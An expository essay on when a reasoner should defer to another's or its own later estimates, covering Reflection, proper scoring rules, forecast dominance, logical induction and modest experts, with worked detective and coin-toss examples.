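# When should a reasoner defer to expectations it regards as more accurate? Reflection and self-trust in logical induction

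## What is it to defer to another reasoner's expectations?

In philosophy, an agent defers to another reasoner when it lets that reasoner's estimates, whatever they turn out to be, govern its own estimates or decisions. A patient who adopts a doctor's estimate of how long recovery will take defers to the doctor, and a sailor who plans the week around a forecast defers to the forecaster. The usual justification is that the other reasoner is more accurate, because it has more evidence, more skill or more time to think. The other reasoner may be the agent itself at a later date.

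Suppose an agent has a slow program that computes 1,000 consecutive decimal digits of π, starting at some very distant position, and counts the sevens. Today, before the program has produced any digits, the agent estimates that the count will be 100, because it knows nothing that favours one digit over another. It also knows that the program will finish the first 600 digits by tomorrow. If those contain 72 sevens, tomorrow's estimate will be 112, since the agent will expect 40 more among the remaining 400 digits. If they contain 51, it will be 91. The agent cannot tell today what tomorrow's estimate will be, but it can ask what count to expect supposing that estimate is 112, and the natural answer is 112.

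X is the number of sevens. An expectation operator assigns an estimate to each uncertain quantity. E is the operator of the agent considering whether to defer, and F is the operator of the other reasoner, here the agent's later self. So E[X] = 100, while F(X) is tomorrow's estimate. The agent does not yet know F(X), so E assigns an estimate to it too. X can also represent the truth of a sentence, with a value of 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The estimate of X is then the sentence's probability.

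An agent's estimate of X is the average of X's possible values, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them. A conditional expectation, E[X | B], is the same average taken over only the possibilities in which B holds. The conditional expectation that matters most for deference is E[X | F(X) = t], the agent's estimate of X on the supposition that the other reasoner's estimate, F(X), is the number t. The agent has this conditional estimate before it hears from the other reasoner. If it then learns only that F(X) = t and revises its beliefs in the standard way, E[X | F(X) = t] becomes its actual estimate of X.

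Calibration, by contrast, is a property of a reasoner's track record. A reasoner is calibrated when, across the occasions on which it gives a particular estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) counts calibration among the marks of good reasoning, and gives the example of an uncalibrated reasoner whose "30%" events happen 80% of the time. But calibrated estimates can still be uninformative. Someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a seven" for every digit of π will be calibrated if a tenth of the digits are sevens, as mathematicians expect but haven't proved, yet these estimates don't help anyone tell which digits are sevens.

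### Uncertainty that more thinking would remove

Garrabrant and his co-authors describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known algorithm. Someone may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, and thinking will not settle that. They may also be unsure because they have not worked out what the algorithm does. For example, it might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which they could settle by thinking for longer. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty. It is the only kind that the agent counting sevens has.

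The standard theory of rational belief, Bayesianism, does not allow uncertainty about provable statements. It requires an agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and to change by conditioning. This means that after learning B, the agent's probability for A becomes its earlier probability for A given B. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. This is then a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies every theorem. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same result by a different argument. Probabilities that obey the laws amount to a distribution over the mathematical structures in which the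 axioms hold. Every provable statement is true in all of those structures, so it has probability 1.

An ideal Bayesian would therefore give the correct number of sevens at once. Its later self would give the same answer, so there would be nothing to defer about. Real reasoners have limited time, and as Yuan observes, their beliefs about mathematics can change simply because they have thought a bit longer. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. This argument does not help real reasoners, because a bookmaker can arrange such bets merely by knowing one logical fact that the agent does not. Garrabrant and colleagues follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in thinking it implausibly strong to require that an agent avoid all such bets.

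The classic results on deference nevertheless concern Bayesians who learn new facts about the world.

### The averaging condition

Suppose a detective gives probability 0.5 to the claim that Miss Scarlet is the murderer. (The suspect comes from Garrabrant and colleagues, the numbers do not.) Tomorrow the laboratory will report whether a fingerprint matches. The detective thinks a match 40% likely. Given a match, her probability of guilt is 0.8, and given no match it is 0.3. Let X be 1 if Scarlet is guilty and 0 if not, and let F be the detective's operator tomorrow. Then

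E[F(X)] = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5 = E[X].

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. The 0.32 is the probability that the print matches and Scarlet is guilty, the 0.18 is the probability that it does not match and she is guilty, and there is no other way for her to be guilty. The same holds for any list of possible evidence B₁, …, Bₙ of which exactly one item is true and the agent will learn which: E[F(X)] is the sum of P(Bᵢ) × E[X | Bᵢ], and that sum is E[X]. The result is the averaging condition:

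E[F(X)] = E[X].

An agent that violates this condition with respect to its later self expects its estimate to move in a known direction, and so by its own standards has a reason to move it now. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) describes a weather forecaster who announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although under his own procedures every possible set of overnight data would bring the figure below 20% by morning. Something is plainly wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen concludes that a current opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might later hold. This principle is looser than the averaging condition, so that it also covers people whose opinions are vague. For an agent with exact probabilities, the averaging condition determines where in that range the current probability must lie.

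But the condition is far too weak as a test of whether to defer. Suppose the detective has an assistant who will see the laboratory's result but takes a match as a sign of innocence and a non-match as a sign of guilt.

| Laboratory result | Probability | Detective's estimate given the result | Assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No match | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

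The assistant's estimates average 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5, so the averaging condition holds exactly. But the assistant changes its estimate in the wrong direction whatever the result. If the detective knows about this habit and hears "0.2", she should infer that the print matched and raise her own estimate to 0.8.

Some algebra shows where the weakness lies. Whatever F is like, E[X] is the average of the conditional estimates E[X | F(X) = t], each counting in proportion to the probability that F(X) = t. The averaging condition makes E[X] equal to the average of the numbers t themselves as well. Subtracting one from the other gives

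Σ P(F(X) = t) × (t − E[X | F(X) = t]) = 0,

where the sum runs over the possible values of t. The bracket is the amount by which the agent thinks the other is overestimating X when the other's estimate is t. Under the averaging condition these amounts only have to cancel overall. The assistant underestimates by 0.6 with probability 0.4 and overestimates by 0.4 with probability 0.6, and the two products are equal.

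Van Fraassen, writing about beliefs that one expects to forget, describes two ways an agent can obey the laws of probability without really deferring to its later self. It may treat its later opinion as irrelevant, so that E[X | F(X) = t] equals E[X] for every t, though he wonders why anybody would then bother to form that opinion. Or it may give the later opinion some value while the numbers happen to balance.

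### Reflection

The obvious repair is to make every bracket zero separately:

E[X | F(X) = t] = t, for every t that F(X) might turn out to be.

This condition is Reflection, which van Fraassen introduced in "Belief and the Will" (1984) for an agent's probabilities and those of its future self. The agent's present probability of a proposition A, given that its later probability of A will be r, should be r. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes agents who satisfy the principle as treating their future selves as experts, and credits that use of "expert" to Haim Gaifman. The averaging condition follows from Reflection, since a sum of zeros is zero. The assistant fails Reflection at both values.

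An agent that satisfies Reflection expects the other to be calibrated at each value the other might state. It need not expect the other to be right, or even to weigh its evidence perfectly. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character of the philosophers Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who thinks he may misjudge his evidence tomorrow but sees no reason to expect an error in one direction more than the other. Suppose that when Joe's estimate is 0.8, his evidence supports 0.9 half the time and 0.7 the other half. Someone who hears "0.8" should still settle on 0.8, because the errors cancel within that single stated value, whereas the assistant's errors cancel only between one value and another. Briggs is unimpressed by this agreement when the expected errors are large, and calls it something of a coincidence, since it then comes from ignorance about how the later judgement will go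 wrong, not from confidence in that judgement.

There is also a route from averages back to Reflection, which van Fraassen takes in the 1995 paper. For a proposition A and a number x, define a quantity q. If F's probability for A is anything other than x, q is 0. If it is x, then q is 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false. In effect q is a bet on A at exactly the odds that F would think fair, and it is off unless F's probability is x. So F's estimate of q will be zero in every case, provided F knows its own estimates. Applying the averaging condition to q gives E[q] = 0. But E[q] works out as

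P(F(A) = x) × (P(A | F(A) = x) − x),

and this is zero only if P(A | F(A) = x) = x, which is Reflection. The backwards assistant shows the calculation at work. With x = 0.2, the detective values the bet at 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24, while the assistant will value it at nothing. The averaging condition is weak when it covers one quantity at a time. Once it covers every quantity, including quantities about F's own estimates, it is as strong as Reflection. The proviso that F knows its own estimates carries real weight here, and a weaker principle called Total Trust exists for experts who do not meet it.

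### Deriving Reflection for a Bayesian

In 1984 van Fraassen defended Reflection by arguing that an agent who violates it can be offered a series of bets that each seem fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. By 1995 he no longer thought such arguments were a good basis for discussion. Briggs derives a qualified form of the principle directly from the laws of probability, for agents who meet certain conditions.

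- The agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and it gives some positive probability to F(X) = t.
- It knows its own present probabilities, including conditional ones.
- The possible bodies of evidence B₁, …, Bₙ, each of them the whole of what the agent might learn in the interval, exclude one another and between them cover every possibility.
- It can reasonably be certain that conditioning is the right way to revise beliefs.
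- It is certain that its later self will in fact revise by conditioning, starting from the agent's present probabilities.
- It is certain that whatever its later self learns will be true.

The proof is short. Since the evidence will be true and the Bᵢ exclude one another, the later self learns Bᵢ exactly when Bᵢ is the case. Since it conditions, its estimate is then E[X | Bᵢ]. To suppose that F(X) = t is therefore to suppose that one of the Bᵢ for which E[X | Bᵢ] = t is the case. The agent's estimate on that supposition is an average of its estimates given each of those Bᵢ:

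E[X | F(X) = t] = Σ P(Bᵢ) E[X | Bᵢ] / Σ P(Bᵢ) = t × Σ P(Bᵢ) / Σ P(Bᵢ) = t,

with all the sums running over the Bᵢ for which E[X | Bᵢ] = t. In the detective's case only one result leads to each estimate, so the average has a single term.

The argument does not require F to be the same person as E. It applies to any reasoner who starts with the agent's probabilities and conditions on more true evidence. A doctor with different training does not start with her patient's probabilities, so a patient who defers to her needs some other reason, such as her track record. The conditions are hard to meet even for one's own future self. Briggs admits that few agents are certain they will keep conditioning, and someone who expects to take a drug that causes false convictions has good reason not to be certain. Aaron Bronfman objects to the assumption that agents have perfect access to their own beliefs,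 because the intuitive case for Reflection (I will reason well and know more) does not seem to need it. He replaces it with a formally weaker assumption of self-trust.

A principle with the same equation as Reflection applies when F is objective chance instead of a reasoner. David Lewis's "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance" (1980) proposes that one's probability for an event, given that its objective chance is x, should be x, provided one has no evidence that bypasses the chance, such as a report of the outcome. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of landing heads gives heads probability 0.5, and probability 0.7 conditional on the chance being 0.7.

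The derivation is of little use to the agent counting sevens. A perfect Bayesian already gives probability 1 to the correct values of the 600 digits that the program will have found by tomorrow, so conditioning on them would change nothing. The estimate of 112 came from treating the digits as if they were drawn at random, which is sensible but ignores logical facts that the laws of probability require an agent to take into account. A bounded reasoner's trust in its later self therefore needs a justification that does not assume logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues prove approximate self-trust results of this kind for logical inductors, whose beliefs need only withstand betting strategies that a computer can generate efficiently.

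## Does expecting someone to be more accurate justify adopting their estimates?

The agent counting sevens doesn't know what its later self will learn, but it can still judge that tomorrow's estimate will probably be closer to the true count than today's. A patient may likewise expect a doctor's estimates to be more accurate than her own, even if the doctor shares none of her starting assumptions. This reason for deferring seems to apply even where the Bayesian derivation of Reflection does not. Whether it justifies deferring depends on how one measures accuracy and on what the agent could do with the other's estimates besides adopting them.

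### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes an estimate x and the true value X and returns a penalty, so lower scores are better. When X is the truth value of a sentence, 1 or 0, the two most familiar rules are:

- the Brier score, (X − x)²
- the logarithmic score, which is −ln x if the sentence is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

An estimate of 0.9 for a true sentence receives a penalty of 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.105 under the logarithmic score. If the sentence is false, the penalties are 0.81 and 2.303. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when a reasoner is certain of a false sentence.

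Both rules are proper, which means that a reasoner expects the lowest penalty from reporting its actual estimate. Suppose its probability for the sentence is p. Under the Brier score it expects the report x to cost

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is smallest at x = p. A rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation, as here. The plain distance between estimate and truth is not a proper score. A reasoner with probability 0.7 expects the report x to cost 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x under that rule, so it would do best to claim certainty.

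There are infinitely many proper rules, and they apply to estimates of any quantity, not only to sentences. Krüger and Ziegel (2018) give the general form in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* and credit it to Savage (1971). For any function φ whose graph curves upwards, the penalty for an estimate x is the gap between the graph and its tangent at x, measured at the true value X. With φ(z) = z², the gap is the squared error, (X − x)².

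### Estimates the agent already knows

Suppose a rival announces that the count of sevens will be 105, and the agent still estimates 100 after taking this into account. The agent expects any fixed estimate x to have a squared error equal to the variance of the count plus (x − 100)². It therefore expects the rival's squared error to be 25 higher than its own. It also expects any other fixed number except 100 to do worse, and the same is true under any strictly proper score, though the size of the gap varies. Under such scores, an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability never expects a known set of estimates to beat its own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) notes that virtually all the major results about accuracy in philosophy require measures for which this is true.

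The agent can therefore expect greater accuracy only from an F whose outputs it does not yet know. If it treats each digit as an independent draw with a one-in-ten chance of being a seven, it expects today's estimate of 100 to have a squared error of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90. Tomorrow only 400 digits will remain unseen, so it expects tomorrow's estimate to have a squared error of 400 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36. It expects this improvement because tomorrow's estimate will depend on the digits it sees before then. It does not expect any number it could name today to be more accurate than 100.

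This also means that a patient who has heard her doctor's estimate and finished thinking about it cannot coherently keep a different estimate while believing that the doctor's is more accurate.

### Four versions of the dominance condition

The dominance condition says that F is at least as accurate as E. This can mean at least four different things.

- **One score.** Under some chosen proper score, E expects F's penalty to be no higher than its own.
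- **All scores.** E expects this under every proper score.
- **No improvement.** E expects F to do at least as well as every function g(F) of F's own estimate. One such function moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.5. Another ignores F and always returns E[X], so F must also do at least as well as E.
- **Every case.** F's estimate is at least as close to the truth as E's, however things turn out.

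The word "dominance" is ambiguous between these. Statisticians use "forecast dominance" for the all-scores version. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) credits the term to Werner Ehm and his co-authors and says that such dominance is rare. In decision theory, one option strongly dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. This is closer to the every-case version.

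Most experts can't meet the every-case version. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, considers it in *Towards formalizing universality* as a way of defining "better-informed", and calls it "totally unachievable" if it has to hold for every quantity. Even an agent that learns a true fact and conditions on it will move in the wrong direction on some claims. Suppose the program finds 72 sevens by tomorrow, which raises the estimate to 112, but only 28 in the last 400 digits. Then the count is 100, so today's estimate was exactly right and tomorrow's better-informed estimate is off by 12. The agent can reasonably hope for greater accuracy in expectation, but not in every case.

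### What squared error rewards

Write F for the other's estimate of X, and m(F) for E[X given F], the estimate the agent would hold after learning F. For any function g,

E[(X − g(F))²] = E[(X − m(F))²] + E[(m(F) − g(F))²].

This follows from squaring X − g(F) = (X − m(F)) + (m(F) − g(F)). The cross term averages to zero because, for each value of F, m(F) − g(F) is fixed and X − m(F) has mean zero.

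If g(F) is F itself, the left side is F's expected squared error. If g(F) is always E[X], the left side is the agent's own, and the last term becomes the variance of m(F), since m(F) has mean E[X]. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(E's expected error) − (F's expected error) = Var(m(F)) − E[(m(F) − F)²].

So F beats E exactly when the mean of (m(F) − F)² is below the variance of m(F). The variance of m(F) measures how informative F is, since it is high when hearing F would change the agent's mind a great deal. The mean of (m(F) − F)² measures how badly calibrated the agent considers F to be. If F is informative enough, it can therefore beat E even when the agent considers it badly calibrated.

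The detective's backwards assistant is an extreme case. When the assistant reports 0.2, the detective should move to 0.8, and when it reports 0.7, she should move to 0.3. The variance of m(F) is therefore 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, the same as if she had seen the laboratory report. But the mean of (m(F) − F)² is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The assistant's expected error therefore exceeds hers by 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, even though it passes on everything the laboratory found.

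In the no-improvement version, the same identity shows that F is at least as good as every g(F) exactly when m(F) = F, which is Reflection for the quantity X. This follows because g appears only in the last term, which is zero when g(F) = m(F) and positive otherwise (ignoring values of F with probability zero). The result holds for any strictly proper score, not just squared error, because given that F = t, the agent's estimate is m(t), and it expects m(t) to score better than any other number.

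Krüger and Ziegel call a forecast with this property auto-calibrated, and say that one can use it "as is", without correcting for bias. Economists test for this property by fitting the line X = α + βF to past forecasts F and outcomes X, and checking whether α is 0 and β is 1.

Reflection amounts to expecting that the best way to use F is to adopt it unchanged. A reasoner can expect F to be more accurate than E without expecting this.

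### The overconfident expert

Suppose the agent gives a sentence probability 0.5. An expert will say either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The agent also knows from the expert's record that sentences it gives 0.9 are true 80% of the time, and sentences it gives 0.1 are true 20% of the time. The expert can tell likely truths from likely falsehoods but is overconfident.

| Estimate used | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
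|---|---|---|
| The agent's 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| The expert's 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.545 |
| 0.8 on hearing 0.9, and 0.2 on hearing 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.500 |

The expert does clearly better on both scores. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. In the decomposition, the gap of 0.08 equals a variance of 0.3² = 0.09 minus a miscalibration of 0.1² = 0.01.

Now someone offers the agent a ticket that costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the sentence is true. If the expert says 0.9 and the agent copies it, the agent will buy the ticket. But the ticket is worth only 0.8 on those occasions, so the agent loses 0.05 on average. The agent would have done better to keep its own estimate of 0.5 and decline the ticket, even though the expert is more accurate.

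The agent should recalibrate, moving to 0.8 when it hears 0.9 and to 0.2 when it hears 0.1. In this case the correction is linear, taking the expert's estimate F to 0.125 + 0.75F. An agent that conditions on what the expert says makes this correction automatically, because the corrected estimate is its own conditional expectation.

Copying the expert is still better than ignoring them if those are the only options and the Brier score reflects what is at stake. Someone may face this choice if they have good reason to think an expert more accurate but no detailed record from which to work out the correction. Even then, whether copying is wise depends on the decisions they will have to make.

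### A score as a collection of bets

The Brier score did not reveal the bad ticket because it combines penalties from tickets at every price between 0 and 1, giving each price equal weight. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every proper score for an average is a weighted mixture of simple scores, one for each threshold θ. The result for sentences is older, and there each simple score corresponds to a ticket that costs θ and pays 1 if the sentence is true. A reasoner buys the ticket if its estimate is above θ. Its penalty is θ if it bought and the sentence is false, and 1 − θ if it declined and the sentence is true.

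For any price between 0.1 and 0.9, the overconfident expert buys on saying 0.9 and declines on saying 0.1. Its expected penalty is then 0.5 × 0.2 × θ + 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − θ) = 0.1, whatever the price. The agent with its fixed 0.5 buys every ticket priced below 0.5 and no others, so it expects a penalty of half of θ or half of 1 − θ, whichever is smaller. At a price of 0.5 the agent's penalty is 0.25 and the expert's is 0.1. At 0.85 the agent's is 0.075 and the expert's is still 0.1. (The gap of 0.025 is half the 0.05 lost on the ticket, because the expert says 0.9 only half the time.)

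The expert does better than the agent at all prices between 0.2 and 0.8 and worse between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9. Below 0.1 and above 0.9, they make the same choices. With the Brier score's weights, the gains total 0.09 and the losses 0.01, as in the decomposition. The gains outweigh the losses because the losses come from narrow bands of prices. But a score that puts nearly all its weight near 0.85 is also proper, and the agent does better than the expert on it. So the expert meets the one-score condition for both familiar scores but fails the all-scores condition.

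An agent can safely copy this expert if it will face only bets at roughly even odds, but if it does not know what bets it will face, it needs the all-scores condition.

The all-scores condition makes copying safe, but copying is not always the best the agent can do. Consider an underconfident expert who says 0.7 when the true rate is 80% and 0.3 when it is 20%. At prices between 0.3 and 0.7, the expert's expected penalty is 0.1, while the agent's is at least 0.15. At all other prices the two act alike. The expert is therefore at least as good under every proper score, yet the agent should still correct the expert's 0.7 to 0.8. If the agent copies the 0.7, it will turn down a ticket that costs 0.75 and is worth 0.8. It would have turned that ticket down without the expert too, so copying does no harm but misses a gain. Dorst and colleagues prove that the all-scores condition is equivalent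 to Total Trust, which is weaker than Reflection and allows this kind of error.

An expert can fail Reflection even if it is closer to the truth than the agent in every case. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, the agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the expert gives a 0.9, and if b is true, the expert gives b 0.8 and a 0.2. The expert is more accurate than the agent either way. But an agent that knows all this and learns that the expert gives a 0.9 can be certain of a, so it should not adopt the expert's estimate.

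The table compares four experts. In each case, the agent's own estimate is 0.5, and the numbers in brackets are what the agent should conclude after hearing the expert's estimate.

| Expert's possible estimates | Better on Brier score? | At least as good on all proper scores? | No function of F improves on F? | Better in every case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (0.8) or 0.1 (0.2) | Yes | No | No | No |
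| 0.7 (0.8) or 0.3 (0.2) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8 (0.8) or 0.2 (0.2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.9 (1) or 0.2 (0) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### One score, but every quantity

The averaging condition becomes as strong as Reflection once it covers every quantity, but the one-score condition does not gain strength in the same way. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to Richard Pettigrew. The numbers below are theirs, but the murder story is added here. The detective gives probability 0.8 to Scarlet being the culprit, 0.1 to Plum and 0.1 to Mustard. An inspector will be certain of the culprit if it is Plum or Mustard. If it is Scarlet, the inspector will give her 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

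The detective expects the inspector to have a lower squared error than she has on every quantity that depends on who did it. For example, the inspector's probability that Scarlet is innocent will be 1 if Scarlet is innocent and 0.4 if Scarlet is guilty, so the detective expects it to have a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128. Her own probability is 0.2, with an expected score of 0.16. Yet the inspector's probability will be at least 0.4 whatever happens. If the inspector bets on the detective's behalf, he will always buy a ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if Scarlet is innocent. The detective values that ticket at 0.2, so she expects in advance to lose 0.1 on it.

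This example bears on a dispute about how to measure accuracy, in which some philosophers have argued that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure. If they are right, an agent can expect someone to be more accurate on every question and still have good reason not to let them decide anything. Dorst and colleagues take the example as support for admitting many measures, since it is natural to think that we let an expert decide *because* we expect the expert to be more accurate. A defender of the Brier score could answer that accuracy is different from usefulness for decisions. Either way, an agent that wants accuracy to justify deference in its decisions needs more than one score.

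### What the expert does not know

The all-scores condition holds in one common situation, when two forecasters both make ideal use of their information and one has all the other's information and more. The better-informed forecaster then does at least as well under every proper score. Krüger and Ziegel credit this result to Holzmann and Eulert (2014), and it applies to a Bayesian's later self. They also prove that one auto-calibrated forecaster dominates another exactly when its forecasts are more spread out, in a precise sense that implies a higher variance. This result is more general because it doesn't require either forecaster to have all the other's information.

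Their example is a sum, X, of four independent quantities, which can be coin tosses worth +1 or −1. Ann sees the first two tosses and gives their sum as her estimate of X. Bob sees only the third and gives its value as his. Both are perfectly calibrated, and Ann dominates Bob under every proper score. Her expected squared error is 2, from the two tosses she has not seen, and his is 3.

But Bob should not copy Ann. Suppose he has seen +1 on the third toss. If Ann then announces 2, he should estimate 3, because she does not know the result of that toss. Using both announcements reduces his expected error to 1. His estimate of X conditional on Ann's saying t is now t + 1, so Reflection fails, even though Ann's long-run record is perfectly calibrated and better than his on every score. Reflection uses the agent's current conditional expectation, which takes into account everything the agent knows.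 Similarly, a patient who has not mentioned a symptom to her doctor should adjust the doctor's estimate to account for it.

Christiano's own definition of dominance in *Towards formalizing universality* deals with this kind of case. He wanted to say when a question-answering system is better-informed than some simpler computation, and he defines the comparison from the standpoint of a third set of beliefs. In the notation used here, F dominates G from the standpoint of E if

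E[X | Φ(F, G)] = E[F(X) | Φ(F, G)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of estimates. A nice property is, roughly, simple to define and does not turn on the exact value of an estimate, a restriction meant to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. Φ might say, for example, that F's estimate of X is close to 5 and G's is close to 8. E must then expect X to be around 5.

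This trust condition involves no score, but the algebra of squared error connects it to one. If m is now the agent's estimate given both F and G, the condition in effect requires m to equal F, so the agent expects no function of F and G to have lower squared error than F alone. Ann does not dominate Bob in this sense, because combining his number with hers improves on hers alone.

The definition is demanding because, as Christiano points out, F has to know every fact that E knows. He also observes that trust depends on how an estimate came about. If two computations give the same output, one through careful work and the other because somebody wrote in a lucky guess, E could reasonably trust only the first.

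### Dominance up to a constant factor

The theory of prediction has another use of the word, which does not say that anyone is more accurate. Let P and Q be two forecasters that assign probabilities to whole sequences of outcomes. Q dominates P in the multiplicative sense if there is a constant c > 0 such that

Q(s) ≥ c × P(s), for every finite sequence s.

A forecaster's total logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability it gives to the whole sequence, because that probability is the product of the probabilities it gives to each outcome in turn. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that Q's total penalty can exceed P's by at most ln(1/c), however long the sequence. If c is 1/1000, the limit is 6.9. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.000007 per prediction, which seems like a very good reason to rely on Q.

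Dominance does not justify relying on Q for any particular prediction, because the constant c limits Q's total excess loss but not when that loss occurs. Suppose P gives rain a 99% chance every day and another forecaster, R, gives it 1%. Let Q be a mixture that starts with a weight of 0.001 on P and 0.999 on R, so that Q dominates P with c = 1/1000. If it rains every day, Q's forecasts on the first four days are 1.1%, 9.8%, 90% and 98.9%. Almost all of Q's excess log loss of 6.9 relative to P falls on the first two days, when anyone who relied on Q would have been unprepared for rain. Waiting for the early mistakes to pass is not enough either. If R had agreed with P for ten years and only then begun to predict sunshine, Q's bad forecasts would have come after ten years.

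Multiplicative dominance does not even rank forecasters. Two mixtures of P and R in different proportions dominate each other, each with its own constant.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors "dominate the universal semimeasure", an idealised predictor that itself dominates every computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences of bits. The theorem bounds how much the beliefs that a logical inductor approaches in the limit can lose in total against any computable predictor. The results about a logical inductor's trust in its own later estimates depend on a different property, that no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices.

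## How can one defer to an expert who doubts its own expertise?

Van Fraassen's argument from averages to Reflection works only if the other reasoner knows its own estimates. A modest expert does not quite meet this condition, because it is not certain that its own estimates are the ones to defer to. No coherent agent can satisfy Reflection towards an expert that it thinks might be modest, even though such doubt looks harmless. Many patients, for example, would think better of a doctor who allowed that a colleague might be the better judge of their case.

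### Why Reflection fails

Suppose an agent wants to defer to whichever of Bob and Carol knows more about some subject, but cannot tell which one does. F is then the set of estimates held by the better-informed person, the expert. Bob assigns probability 0.8 to the claim that Bob is the expert, and Carol assigns probability 0.3 to the same claim. Let X be 1 if Bob is the expert and 0 if Carol is.

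1. If Bob is the expert, F(X) is 0.8. If Carol is, F(X) is 0.3.
2. Reflection therefore requires that E[X | F(X) = 0.8] = 0.8.
3. But F(X) is 0.8 only if Bob is the expert, so to suppose that F(X) = 0.8 is to suppose that X = 1.
4. By the laws of probability, E[X | F(X) = 0.8] = 1.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. Carol's 0.3 matters very little. If she too gave Bob 0.8, this X would not expose the problem. But Bob and Carol must disagree about something if it matters which of them is the expert, so the contradiction returns once the agent supposes that the expert has all of Bob's estimates. The agent can avoid this only by giving zero probability to Bob being the expert, since Reflection then has no conditional estimate to constrain. Carol has doubts as well, so the agent would have to rule her out too.

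Bob knows what he himself thinks, but he isn't sure that he is the expert, so he doesn't know what the expert thinks. That is why van Fraassen's argument doesn't apply to him.

Objective chance can also be a modest expert. On some theories, the pattern of events over all of history, including the future, determines the chances. Suppose half of all coin tosses, past and future, land heads, and the chance of heads is therefore 0.5. There is then some small chance that every toss from now on will land heads. But if that happened, more than half of all tosses would land heads, and the chance would not be 0.5. So the chances give some probability to the chances being different from what they are.

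Evidence may be modest too. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines two people looking at a pair of spoons. One of them is fairly confident that the top spoon is longer, as she should be. She then learns that her colleague, who has the same evidence, is not confident of this. If she were certain what their evidence supports, she would have to conclude that her colleague had misread it, and she would learn nothing about the spoons from the disagreement. So if she ought to become less confident, as most philosophers who write about disagreement believe, she cannot have been certain what the evidence supported.

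A reader of *Deference and Delegation*, a series of LessWrong posts that presents the theory below informally, questioned whether "Bob is the expert" is the sort of claim that can have a probability, and asked whether the theory could do without such propositions. The reply was that the theory needs no metaphysical fact of expertise, because it concerns how an agent's probabilities relate to some other set of probabilities that the agent does not know. This seems right. Formally, there is only a set of possible worlds and, for each world, a set of estimates, and "Bob is the expert" names the worlds in which those estimates are Bob's. Something must still settle which worlds those are. For example, the agent might have decided to use the estimates of whoever scores higher on tomorrow's test, and Bob's 0.8 would then be his probability that he scores higher. When F is the agent's own later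 self, the word "expert" is unnecessary, and that self is modest if it is unsure exactly what its own estimates are.

### New Reflection and the anti-expert

Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*, and Adam Elga, in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013), are among those who proposed a repair, Hall for chance and Elga for beliefs about what it is rational to believe. The idea is that an agent who supposes that Bob is the expert is using information that Bob doesn't have. It should therefore adopt the estimates Bob would have if he learned that he was the expert. Writing G for one particular set of estimates, such as Bob's, New Reflection is

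E[X | F = G] = G[X | F = G], for every X.

In Bob's case both sides equal 1, so the contradiction disappears. For an expert with no doubts about its own status, the condition on the right changes nothing, so New Reflection is the same as Reflection.

Dorst and colleagues accept New Reflection as a necessary condition for deference but show that it is far from sufficient. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two possible worlds, a and b, while the expert assigns 0.2 to whichever world is actual and 0.8 to the other. The expert assigns 0.2 to a only in world a, so learning that estimate would make both the agent and the expert certain of a. The same holds for b, so New Reflection is satisfied even though the expert always favors the wrong world.

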